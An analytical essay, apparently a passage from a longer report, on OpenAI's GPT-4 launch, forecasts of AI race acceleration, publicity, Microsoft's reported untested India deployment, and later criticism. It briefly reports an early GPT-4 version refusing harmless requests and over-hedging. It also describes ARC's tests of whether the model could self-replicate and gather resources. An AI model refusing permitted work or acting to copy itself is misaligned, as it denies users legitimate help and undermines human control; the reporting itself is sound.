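| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

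The forecasters came close on two of the five technical tests and underestimated Cybench by 20 points. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was out of date and too low. The three companies' annualised revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

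Revenue is closer than a test score to what drives a race between companies, so this result is the more worrying one for OpenAI's exercise. Some forecasters also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They made a similar mistake about OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks, giving a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers would rise from medium to high, which it did. Both errors seem to have come partly from misjudging how companies would behave, which was all that OpenAI asked its forecasters to predict in 2022 or 2023.

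Epoch AI's 421 forecasters are an imperfect comparison for OpenAI's. Epoch AI recruited them mainly through posts on X and a newsletter and did not select them for accuracy. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. OpenAI's forecasters had better forecasting credentials and perhaps knew less about the industry. However, Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI models could help people with dangerous biology.

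Forecasters who make errors of this kind can still compare two launch dates correctly. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of racing after a March launch and 20% after a September one, when the true chances are 60% and 50%, both estimates are far too low, but the estimated effect of the delay, a drop of 10 percentage points, is correct. The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, and OpenAI reported only the direction. It is believable that a later launch would postpone some responses, even without evidence of the forecasters' track record. Their skill would have mattered most for the numbers, which remain unpublished.

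### The study of international stability

OpenAI ran a second evaluation to learn how GPT-4 would affect stability between countries and which underlying conditions speed up AI development. The company published the result on the day it released GPT-4, when most of that impact still lay in the future, so the finding was largely another forecast. The system card does not describe the evaluation's method or indicate whether the recruited forecasters took part.

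The evaluation found that GPT-4 would most likely have an international effect by increasing demand for competitor products in other countries. After seeing GPT-4, a foreign government or company might want a similar model that worked better in its own language or did not depend on an American supplier. Local developers would then have customers, and perhaps state support, before they had a model as good as GPT-4.

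OpenAI would find it hard to prevent this kind of acceleration by changing the launch. A delay would postpone the demand. A quieter announcement would reduce it only if foreign buyers didn't notice the product, and they probably would notice one that was new and easy to use. Offering GPT-4 in more countries might satisfy some of the demand, but it would also show more people what they could have. The missing result on commercialisation would have been useful here too, since the terms of sale could include where OpenAI sold access.

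OpenAI also compiled what it calls a lengthy list of factors that can act as accelerants, and names four: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists, and existing formal export control agreements. It does not explain how any of them works, but some mechanisms are likely. Subsidies can let a company enter a race that private investors would not fund. Allied states may share computing power or research without a treaty that outsiders can inspect. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. It spreads when researchers change jobs or work together, so a company can lose some of its advantage even if it publishes no technical details.

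Export controls can speed up a country's progress if losing access to foreign chips or software leads it to invest in making its own, even though governments use them to slow others down. All four factors depend mainly on governments and on the movement of scientists, which OpenAI could not control as it could a launch date.

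## The launch compared with the forecasts (November 2022–March 2023)

OpenAI heavily promoted GPT-4's public launch, although the forecasters had predicted that a quieter one would reduce acceleration. OpenAI comes closest to explaining this choice in the system card when it remarks on the limits of quiet publicity, almost certainly referring to ChatGPT.

### What followed ChatGPT's quiet release

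OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", meaning an unfinished product that people are invited to try and comment on. It held no launch event and announced the release in a blog post that listed the chatbot's limitations. Software developers could already pay to use similar models, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser use one for free by typing ordinary sentences.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Many of them posted their conversations on social media, which gave OpenAI a lot of publicity that it couldn't have prevented by choosing not to promote ChatGPT.

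Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, summoned four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022, disrupting their weekend. According to Fortune (2023), Google had been cautious about releasing this kind of technology, but pressure from ChatGPT's popularity led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to announce a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The announcement came 68 days after ChatGPT's release, before Google was ready to offer Bard to the general public.

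Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day. According to Neuron Makers' *Code Red*, a secondary history, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that morning, "I want people to know that we made them dance", referring to Google. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Nadella was publicly enjoying the kind of reaction that OpenAI would describe as a danger five weeks later. He was, however, talking about competition in web search, where a new challenger is usually good for customers.

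The reaction had also spread beyond the United States. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* noted that Baidu, a Chinese search company, reportedly planned to add a chatbot to its search engine in March. Foreign demand for competing products, which OpenAI expected GPT-4 to increase, therefore existed before the launch.

There is good evidence that ChatGPT prompted Google to release Bard, since Google had held back similar technology and changed course soon after ChatGPT became popular. The evidence is weaker for Bing, because OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began exploring how to use it in search before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have affected when Bing's chatbot appeared, but Microsoft would probably have released one anyway. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website about the broader industry, ChatGPT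 "probably pushed others to deployment".

These events are better evidence of how soon companies released products than of whether they took less care. ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress* cites a Wall Street Journal report that early testers were complaining of mistakes and disturbing responses. Microsoft had taken the precaution of opening the new Bing only to a select group at first, and it is unclear whether longer testing would have caught the problems.

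The race was well under way by 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. Google and the AI company Anthropic both announced products that day, so they must have prepared them earlier. ChatGPT had already set off some of that spring's competition, so GPT-4's launch can't account for all of it.

### Whether ChatGPT made quiet publicity pointless

OpenAI did not say that it promoted GPT-4 because ChatGPT had succeeded. If that was the reason, the reasoning has a gap. ChatGPT showed that rivals may respond to a launch with little publicity, but OpenAI had to decide whether more publicity would make them respond more.

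An invented example shows how little one case can settle. Suppose that someone considers two views equally likely:

- Publicity makes no difference, and a major rival has a 90% chance of responding within three months of any launch.
- Publicity matters, and the chance is 90% after a loud launch but 70% after a quiet one.

A rival then responds to a quiet launch. The probability that publicity makes no difference rises from 50% to

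0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

The response is likely on either view, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who already believed the forecasters should still mostly believe them.

A quiet strategy was also unusually hard to apply to ChatGPT, because it was free and open to everyone. OpenAI limited its remark to "novel accessible capabilities". GPT-4 was novel, but using it under its own name required a paid subscription or a place on a waiting list. Because fewer people could try it, a quiet launch might have taken longer to attract attention.

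The better argument for OpenAI is that even a short blog post would probably have become international news by the evening. By March 2023 journalists were already following the company closely, and millions of people were using ChatGPT, where GPT-4 would appear. Google had also been hurrying for three months, so more publicity could not have sped it up as much.

But publicity affects what rivals learn as well as whether they notice. OpenAI could have released GPT-4 without exam results or a demonstration and left others to work out how good it was. Competitors would have run their own tests once they had access, so this might have delayed them by only weeks. Investors and executives who don't run such tests might have taken longer to be impressed.

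### Six months, eight months or seven

OpenAI changed its account of how long it had waited to launch GPT-4. Readers quoted the wording as "eight months" in March 2023. The current wording is "six months," with a new footnote in which OpenAI says it began some safety work even earlier, such as testing earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

OpenAI does not appear to have announced the edit, and the exact date is unclear. OpenAI made it after the launch but before adding a paragraph that mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator released in autumn 2023. In its launch announcement, OpenAI had already said that it spent six months aligning the model, so it may simply have wanted its documents to agree.

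Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August". That is a little over seven months before 14 March, or eight calendar months if August and March both count. Six full months would start in mid-September. Given the footnote about earlier work, all three statements can describe the same events, so the edit is poor evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated its patience.

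### How much of the wait was a delay

Much of the work in those months would have been necessary for any company that wanted to sell GPT-4.

The model was hard to use after its first stage of training, and OpenAI says that outside experts struggled to find problems with it in that state. An early fine-tuned version sometimes refused harmless requests and hedged too much. OpenAI's work to reduce false statements raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from about 30% to about 60%. In blind comparisons with GPT-3.5, people preferred the answers from the launch version of GPT-4 on 70.2% of prompts.

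These improvements made GPT-4 safer, but they also made it a better product. OpenAI staff were still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. Such late testing would be surprising if GPT-4 had been finished for months and OpenAI was holding it back only to avoid a race. It doesn't rule out a deliberate delay, since a company that had decided to wait might well use the extra time for more testing.

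OpenAI also showed less restraint in delaying GPT-4 than it seems, because it released ChatGPT in November, in the middle of the wait. That release hastened the competition, so if the delay was partly meant to avoid alarming Google, ChatGPT largely defeated that purpose. OpenAI then used ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate to make GPT-4 more reliable.

The forecasts are undated, so OpenAI may still have postponed GPT-4 because of them at an earlier point. If the forecasters answered in October 2022, for example, and the company was then planning a January launch, waiting until March would have meant accepting two months of the six-month delay they considered. If the launch had been planned for September 2022, OpenAI would have waited the full six months.

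OpenAI is unlikely to have waited six months because of the forecast. It had good reason to report such a delay but did not, and instead said that concern about acceleration was "one of the reasons" for its safety work. A shorter delay is more plausible, because a company might not mention moving a launch by a few weeks.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Before the launch, the public was using GPT-4 through Bing, but Microsoft described it only as a next-generation OpenAI model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Rivals with access to Bing could therefore try GPT-4 for up to five weeks without knowing its name.

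Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing complicates the comparison between a March launch and a September one. If OpenAI had delayed only its own release, Microsoft could have kept GPT-4 in Bing, where competitors could have continued to study it. Holding GPT-4 back completely would have required Microsoft to withdraw a product it had just promoted around the world. OpenAI does not say whether the six-month delay that the forecasters considered included Microsoft's products. If it did not, they may have been considering a much weaker measure than a reader would assume.

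GPT-4 had apparently reached some users before that. In June 2024 the NZ Herald carried a New York Times article about Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the four employees OpenAI credited with the acceleration forecasting. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did so without first getting approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board.

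Microsoft (2023) had described that board in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. If Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing in India without a review, it bypassed a procedure it later presented as an example of good practice.

Microsoft at first denied the claim, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, while an OpenAI spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor, in February 2023, that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement leaves open whether Microsoft added GPT-4 to the tests in 2022.

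Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. It also says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

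Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to this account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India although OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, another board member, heard about the test informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam adds that Microsoft eventually confirmed the test.

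It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test in advance and whether competition with Google was the reason for skipping the review. If OpenAI did advise against the test, it did not fully control when people first used its model. OpenAI's forecasters were estimating the effects of a delay that might have depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

The test seems to have drawn little reaction from rivals, and the claim that it involved GPT-4 became widely known only in 2024. A company can thus deploy a new model without drawing much attention if it puts the model inside an existing product and does not tell users. But people cannot judge or consent to a risk they don't know about, a drawback that the forecasters' "quieter communications strategy" need not have had.

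### Publicity in 2020 and in 2023

Since the forecasters' point of comparison was GPT-3's launch, it is also the standard for judging GPT-4's.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020. Two weeks later it announced a private trial for developers, named a few early customers and invited others to apply. Most of the excitement came in July, when developers with access posted striking examples on Twitter. Sam Altman tried to calm it, writing that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much".

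OpenAI did considerably more to promote GPT-4:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Research paper, then a blog post about developer access two weeks later | Blog post, product page, technical report and system card on one day |
| Demonstration by OpenAI | No livestreamed launch demonstration | Livestream by the company's president, Greg Brockman |
| Evidence of ability | Mostly academic benchmarks | Academic benchmarks and exams written for people, including the bar exam |
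| Named early users | A few, including Quizlet and Reddit | Several, including Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley and Khan Academy |
| Access on the first day | Selected developers | All paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |

In the livestream, Brockman photographed a rough sketch of a web page, and GPT-4 wrote the code for a working version. Viewers could understand this without technical knowledge. The bar exam result was also easy to understand, because most investors know that the exam is hard to pass, while few know what a score on an academic language benchmark means.

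*GPT-4 Release*, a briefing from MoFo, a law firm whose clients included OpenAI, noted that the launch "quickly garnered broad media coverage". The day after the launch, Kahn (2023) quoted Ilya Sutskever in the headline *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. NZ Herald ran a New York Times report that GPT-4 would "up the ante" in Silicon Valley's race to embrace AI.

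BuzzFeed News called GPT-4 by far the most significant of that week's AI announcements. It also quoted Neil Sahota, an adviser to the United Nations on AI: "everyone wants to out-hype the competition right now". If he was right, each company had a reason to promote its products more because its competitors were doing so, and a company that kept quiet risked losing more customers and recruits to them than it would have in 2020.

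Coverage is an imperfect measure of a communications strategy. GPT-3 became famous after a fairly restrained launch, and GPT-4 would have received attention whatever OpenAI did. Altman also told the public that GPT-4 was still flawed and limited, much as he had played down GPT-3. But the livestream, the partners and the exam scores were OpenAI's own choices, and in each case it did at least as much as it had in 2020.

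### The paid tier and the waiting list

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription, in February 2023. When GPT-4 launched, subscribers could use it with a limit on the number of messages, while free users stayed on GPT-3.5. Developers admitted from a waiting list could use GPT-4 through the API, which lets other programs send it requests. They paid $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) sent and $0.06 per 1,000 received, 15 to 30 times the price of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's ability to read images from nearly everyone and tested it with a single partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people.

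These terms kept GPT-4 from spreading as fast as ChatGPT had. That could have eased the pressure on rivals, since fewer of their users would switch to a product that cost $20 a month. But OpenAI also said it expected to be severely short of computing capacity, so it would have needed limits even without concern about racing.

Charging for the model could also have sped up the race. Subscriptions show investors that people are willing to pay and not just curious, and a rival's executives can take that evidence to their own board. Sales to developers can also speed up development. In the system card's discussion of economic effects, OpenAI says it expects GPT-4 to accelerate the development of new applications built on generative models, and that the overall pace of technological development may plausibly increase, especially for better AI systems. Its launch partners had told it that GPT-4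 made it easier to build applications that had been impractical with GPT-3.5.

Since OpenAI published no forecast on commercialisation, the paid tier and the waiting list cannot count for or against it in this comparison.

### The details OpenAI withheld

OpenAI disclosed less technical detail about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3 in 2020. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and listed its sources of training text with the share of each. A well-funded competitor could use the paper as a rough guide to building a similar model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training sources and architecture.

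OpenAI did disclose some information about GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a research centre's transparency scorecard on the model, gave the company credit for explaining how it curated its data, because the system card describes how it filtered out some erotic content. The scorecard gave no credit for data augmentation, meaning any steps taken to expand the training data, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it.

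Withholding these details probably slowed imitation somewhat, because rivals had to run expensive experiments with large models to find out which designs worked. But they could still learn from the technical report that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance mostly accurately from much smaller models. That would encourage a company considering a very expensive training run, because it suggests that the company can use much smaller runs to tell in advance whether the money will be well spent.

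The secrecy is also hard to attribute to concern about racing, because a company that cared only about profit would have withheld the same details. OpenAI gave up little by withholding them, whereas a delay or a quieter launch would have reduced its revenue or the attention it received.

### How the launch measures up

"Followed" here means only that the launch resembled the version that the forecasters associated with less acceleration.

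| Feature | Forecast | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A further six months' delay would reduce acceleration | Not followed after March 2023. Unknown whether OpenAI had postponed an earlier date |
| Publicity | A quieter strategy than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration | Not followed |
| Commercialisation | None published | Unknown |

Withholding technical details may have been among the other measures that the forecasters expected to help, but OpenAI has not named them.

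## Criticism of the launch and the replies (2023–2025)

Many people criticised GPT-4's launch, but very few mentioned the forecasts. Most objected to the pace of AI development in general, to OpenAI's secrecy or to ChatGPT. The main public discussion of the system card's passage on acceleration appears to be a short exchange soon after the launch on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about risks from AI.

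### The discussion on LessWrong

One commenter quoted the passage and agreed with OpenAI's reasons for disliking arms races, but saw "a very obvious gap" between the company's concern and its actions. OpenAI had explained why it doubted that quiet publicity would work but not why it didn't wait another six months, an omission the commenter marked with four question marks.

The commenter later guessed that OpenAI may have thought six more months would add little, because it had already waited eight, according to the system card's wording at the time.

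That guess fits safety testing better than racing. Testers tend to find the most obvious faults first, so a seventh month of testing probably achieves less than the first. But if rivals start to hurry only when they see the model, each extra month of waiting delays their reaction by about a month, however long the company has already waited. Waiting longer loses this benefit if rivals are already hurrying, as Google was because of ChatGPT, so the guess may be right for a different reason.

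Others answered that the text didn't show whether the forecasts had already delayed the launch. The first commenter then noticed that, according to the system card, GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and promised to edit the post to be fairer. Someone replied that the August date proved little, because if OpenAI had released GPT-4 after twelve months, it could have written just as truthfully that it had spent twelve months testing and improving the model. The first commenter agreed.

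These replies weaken the criticism but don't fully answer it. Even if OpenAI had already waited because of the forecasts, it gave no reason for rejecting the further delay.

The same ambiguity came up in a bet on the forum, which would be cancelled if major AI developers deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing counted as a slowdown. Another participant wasn't sure, because OpenAI seemed to have built the model very fast and then taken its time before releasing it.

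### Costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) is a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board. The three examined how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, and recommended "costly signals", meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it doesn't follow through. They described four kinds:

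- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing or damaging to break, such as a commitment to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price in the future, such as continued checks on an AI system.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the outset for something that may later recover the expense, such as research into models that people can interpret more easily.

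Suppose, using invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $50 million to any company and that a six-month delay costs $80 million in revenue. A company that doesn't mind racing would lose $30 million by waiting, so it launches. A company that also values a slower race at $40 million would gain $10 million by waiting. Because the delay costs more than the reputation is worth, observers who see a company wait can infer that it cares about slowing the race.

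If the delay cost only $20 million, both companies would wait and observers would learn nothing. If it cost $100 million, neither would. With R for the value of the reputation, W for the value a careful company places on a slower race and C for the cost of waiting, the delay reveals something when

R < C < R + W.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used the GPT-4 system card as one of their examples. They thought researchers had received it well, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI presumably saw no need to publish such detailed safety tests for ChatGPT because the company's customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely.

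According to the brief, competitors hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products. The three found this strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

Google's fast track for reviews is relevant to safety standards, for which there is less evidence than for release dates. It is only suggestive, because a faster review can be thorough and the existence of a fast track doesn't show which checks, if any, Google dropped.

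Imbrie, Daniels and Toner relied on ChatGPT to explain why the system card fell short as a signal. They did not bring in the forecasters, though the forecasts would have suited their argument. A six-month delay would have cost OpenAI far more than writing a system card, so it could have been a stronger signal. But the delay would have had to be public to work as a signal, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's existence largely secret while testing it.

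### Anthropic's delay of Claude

The brief contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost. They believed the company had accepted this cost to encourage responsible norms in the industry, and had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. Orland (2023) quoted their description of the delay as a deliberate decision to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype".

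The delayed release of Claude is the closest real example of the restraint that OpenAI's forecasters considered, but it is unclear how much it slowed the race. One LessWrong commenter claimed that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do before its release, and gave a probability of about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. This is a guess without published evidence. If it is right, holding a model back from the public may do little to slow a race when rivals hear about the model privately.

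A reader commenting on Orland's article objected that nobody would ever release an AI model if every company waited for another to go first. Another reader replied that the brief was about how policymakers can judge companies' intentions, and was not an instruction for OpenAI to copy Anthropic.

The objection matters more for OpenAI than it did for Anthropic. OpenAI had the strongest model, so following Anthropic's example would have meant waiting for its rivals to catch up, however long that took. In the 2013 racing model, a leader that gives up its whole lead can no longer take any precautions without falling behind. A six-month delay avoids this problem because it ends on a fixed date, whatever other companies do.

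### Altman's objection and the board dispute

Altman reprimanded Toner over the brief and tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which followed a New York Times report. In an email that the Times obtained, he called the brief dangerous to OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

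Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later. Fortune (2024) reported her view that the conflict reached a crisis after the brief, but that the four had stopped believing Altman after years of similar problems. Willison (2023) quoted the essayist Gwern, who thought Altman had used an "inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to gain a majority on the board. Neither explanation concerns GPT-4's launch date.

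### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety procedures, and they asked governments to impose the pause if developers did not act quickly.

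The matching length makes this proposal easy to confuse with the delay that OpenAI's forecasters considered, but the two are very different:

| | Delay in release | Pause in training |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The launch of GPT-4 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Who has to act | OpenAI, and perhaps Microsoft | Every developer |
| What OpenAI can still do | Train stronger models | Sell GPT-4 |
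| What rivals can still do | Train any model | Train models up to GPT-4's level |

Someone could reasonably support delaying GPT-4's launch without supporting a pause in training, or the reverse. The forecasters' prediction is not evidence that a pause would work, because a pause would depend on companies cooperating and perhaps on governments enforcing it.

Altman replied at an MIT event in April. He agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also denied a claim in an early version of the letter that OpenAI was training GPT-5.

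Altman testified to the United States Senate on 16 May that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. He preferred audits and safety standards to a six-month pause, and asked what developers would do when the pause ended.

Altman's question is a good one to ask about a pause meant to give researchers time to solve a safety problem, since they may not solve it by the deadline. It is a weaker objection to a delay meant to slow a race, because postponing rivals' reactions is itself the benefit. His other objections were about training, so they do not explain why OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March rather than September.

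### OpenAI's case for early release

Altman had made OpenAI's case for early releases in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, 18 days before the launch. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one. Releasing a series of increasingly capable models would let people see the benefits and problems for themselves and give governments time to regulate. OpenAI would also learn from each release and avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

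Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment and wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. His policy of early release therefore still allowed OpenAI to delay a model over concerns about racing, the risk its forecasters had examined.

There is some evidence that OpenAI learned from earlier releases, since it used ChatGPT data to make GPT-4 more reliable. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information that was missing from a text it had been told to rely on. GPT-4 was also a stronger model to begin with, so these figures do not measure how much the ChatGPT data helped.

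Wide release can also reveal problems that testers miss. Most of the outside experts who tested GPT-4 had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that their backgrounds probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them. People using the model in other languages and for other kinds of work would find different faults.

Waiting six months would have postponed many of these lessons, but OpenAI would have kept learning from ChatGPT and from Bing, which already used GPT-4. It could also have gradually widened access to GPT-4 under its own name. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, according to its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, who said it released the model "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). A release to a small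 group uncovers fewer rare problems than a public one, but it also gives rivals and investors less to react to.

Another six months before the launch might also have given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, time to complete its tests of GPT-4. ARC tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. But it never had access to the launch version, which was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test that version, with further training for the task, before anyone could reliably judge the risk. A company deciding whether to delay should count the benefit of such testing as well as any effect on the race.

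When OpenAI restated its policy in 2025, Robert Trager, who worked on the 2023 model of races between states, told Nolan that releasing models to learn from them works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. GPT-4 was a large step up from GPT-3.5, so Altman's argument for gradual change supports releasing intermediate versions more clearly than it supports launching the finished GPT-4 in March.

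### Whether a delay would create an overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also warned of a "compute overhang", the unused computing power that would build up if developers stopped training larger models while chips kept improving and getting cheaper. If they later resumed, they might be able to train a much more powerful model all at once. Altman thought that reaching AGI sooner might make the later transition more gradual, because less unused computing power would have built up.

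This is an argument against pausing training, and it hardly applies to a delayed release. OpenAI could have kept using its chips to train and test other models while it held GPT-4 back.

A delayed release can create a different kind of overhang, a gap between what a company's models can do and what the public has seen. Suppose OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in March 2023 and a stronger model in September 2024. People would have eighteen months to get used to GPT-4 before the next model. Delaying only GPT-4 by six months would cut that to twelve months, while delaying both models by six months would leave it at eighteen.

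The harm from a delay therefore depends on whether the next release is delayed too. Losing six months of adjustment is harmful, but the delay makes GPT-4 itself a bigger jump only if OpenAI uses the time to make the model more capable.

Launching early can also increase the supply of computing power. A successful product encourages investors to pay for more chips and data centres, which developers can later use to train larger models. If GPT-4's launch had that effect, it would have worked against Altman's aim of keeping progress gradual.

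A delay of several years might build up a dangerous overhang of either kind. A six-month delay would probably add little overhang, though the benefit of delaying the race might also be small.

### Whether waiting would help less careful rivals

During the board dispute, some of Altman's defenders also justified OpenAI's pace by arguing online that if the company held back, more aggressive companies or China would take its place. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American AI companies and policymakers still shared this fear about China in July 2026, and that Chinese models which anyone can download were closing the gap.

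This argument fits GPT-4's launch poorly. OpenAI's most prominent American competitors in March 2023 were Google and Anthropic, and both had been more cautious than OpenAI about releasing chatbots. OpenAI would also have kept its technical lead as long as it continued to improve its models in private.

Some defenders compared AI to the atomic bomb, which they thought other countries would have built eventually even if its inventors had refused. But OpenAI's forecasters predicted only slower competition. Even an inevitable technology can do less harm if it arrives later, when safety research and regulation have had more time.

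The argument is stronger on money and norms. OpenAI needed revenue and investment to train its next models, and a rival that launched first might have taken both. The first company to release a model as strong as GPT-4 could also influence what customers and regulators expected of later ones. OpenAI published a system card with the model. A less careful company might not have, which would have helped spread bad norms, something OpenAI counted as part of acceleration risk.

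### Whether the warnings were hype

Some critics thought dramatic warnings about AI mainly served to make the technology look powerful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the harms of large language models, replied to the pause letter on 31 March 2023. They supported some of its proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted people to pay more attention to harms that AI companies were already causing, including worker exploitation and the concentration of power.

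Some critics had similarly questioned whether OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 were a publicity stunt when it withheld the full version in 2019, according to Nolan. The psychologist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety "a way to hype AGI".

None of these critics was discussing the forecasts, and their charge doesn't fit the forecasts well. A warning that a model might start a race does make the model sound impressive, but OpenAI put this one deep in a technical document. OpenAI also included a prediction that another launch plan would have caused less acceleration, which was more useful to the company's critics than to its sales staff.

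Racing can also do harm even if AGI is far away or never arrives. A company that rushes to release an ordinary chatbot may expose private data or mislead its users. Hype can make a race worse because companies and investors act on what they believe AI will soon be able to do, whether or not they are right.

### Testimony from former employees

Of the former employees' accounts, Kokotajlo's bears most directly on the launch decision, because OpenAI credited him with work on the acceleration forecasts. He claimed that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval, but that concerns the model's release, not the choice of a March launch. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. That August he told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Both statements concern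 OpenAI's conduct generally, and he does not appear to have said publicly whether the forecasts affected GPT-4's launch date.

Brundage, whom OpenAI also credited in GPT-4's technical report, criticised the company's attitude to caution in March 2025. OpenAI had just written that it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, denied that this was the reason. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be setting a standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and otherwise "just keep shipping".

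His criticism was about GPT-2 and OpenAI's policy in 2025, not GPT-4. But the standard he described would rule out delaying any launch over an acceleration forecast, because such a forecast gives only a probability that other companies will behave differently, and the resulting harm may be years away. No evidence shows whether OpenAI's leaders applied that standard in March 2023.

Steven Adler, another contributor to GPT-4, led safety work on OpenAI's product launches and left in late 2024 after four years at the company. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quoted his warning that "an AGI race is a very risky gamble". Adler believed developers were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", because even if one developer wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up.

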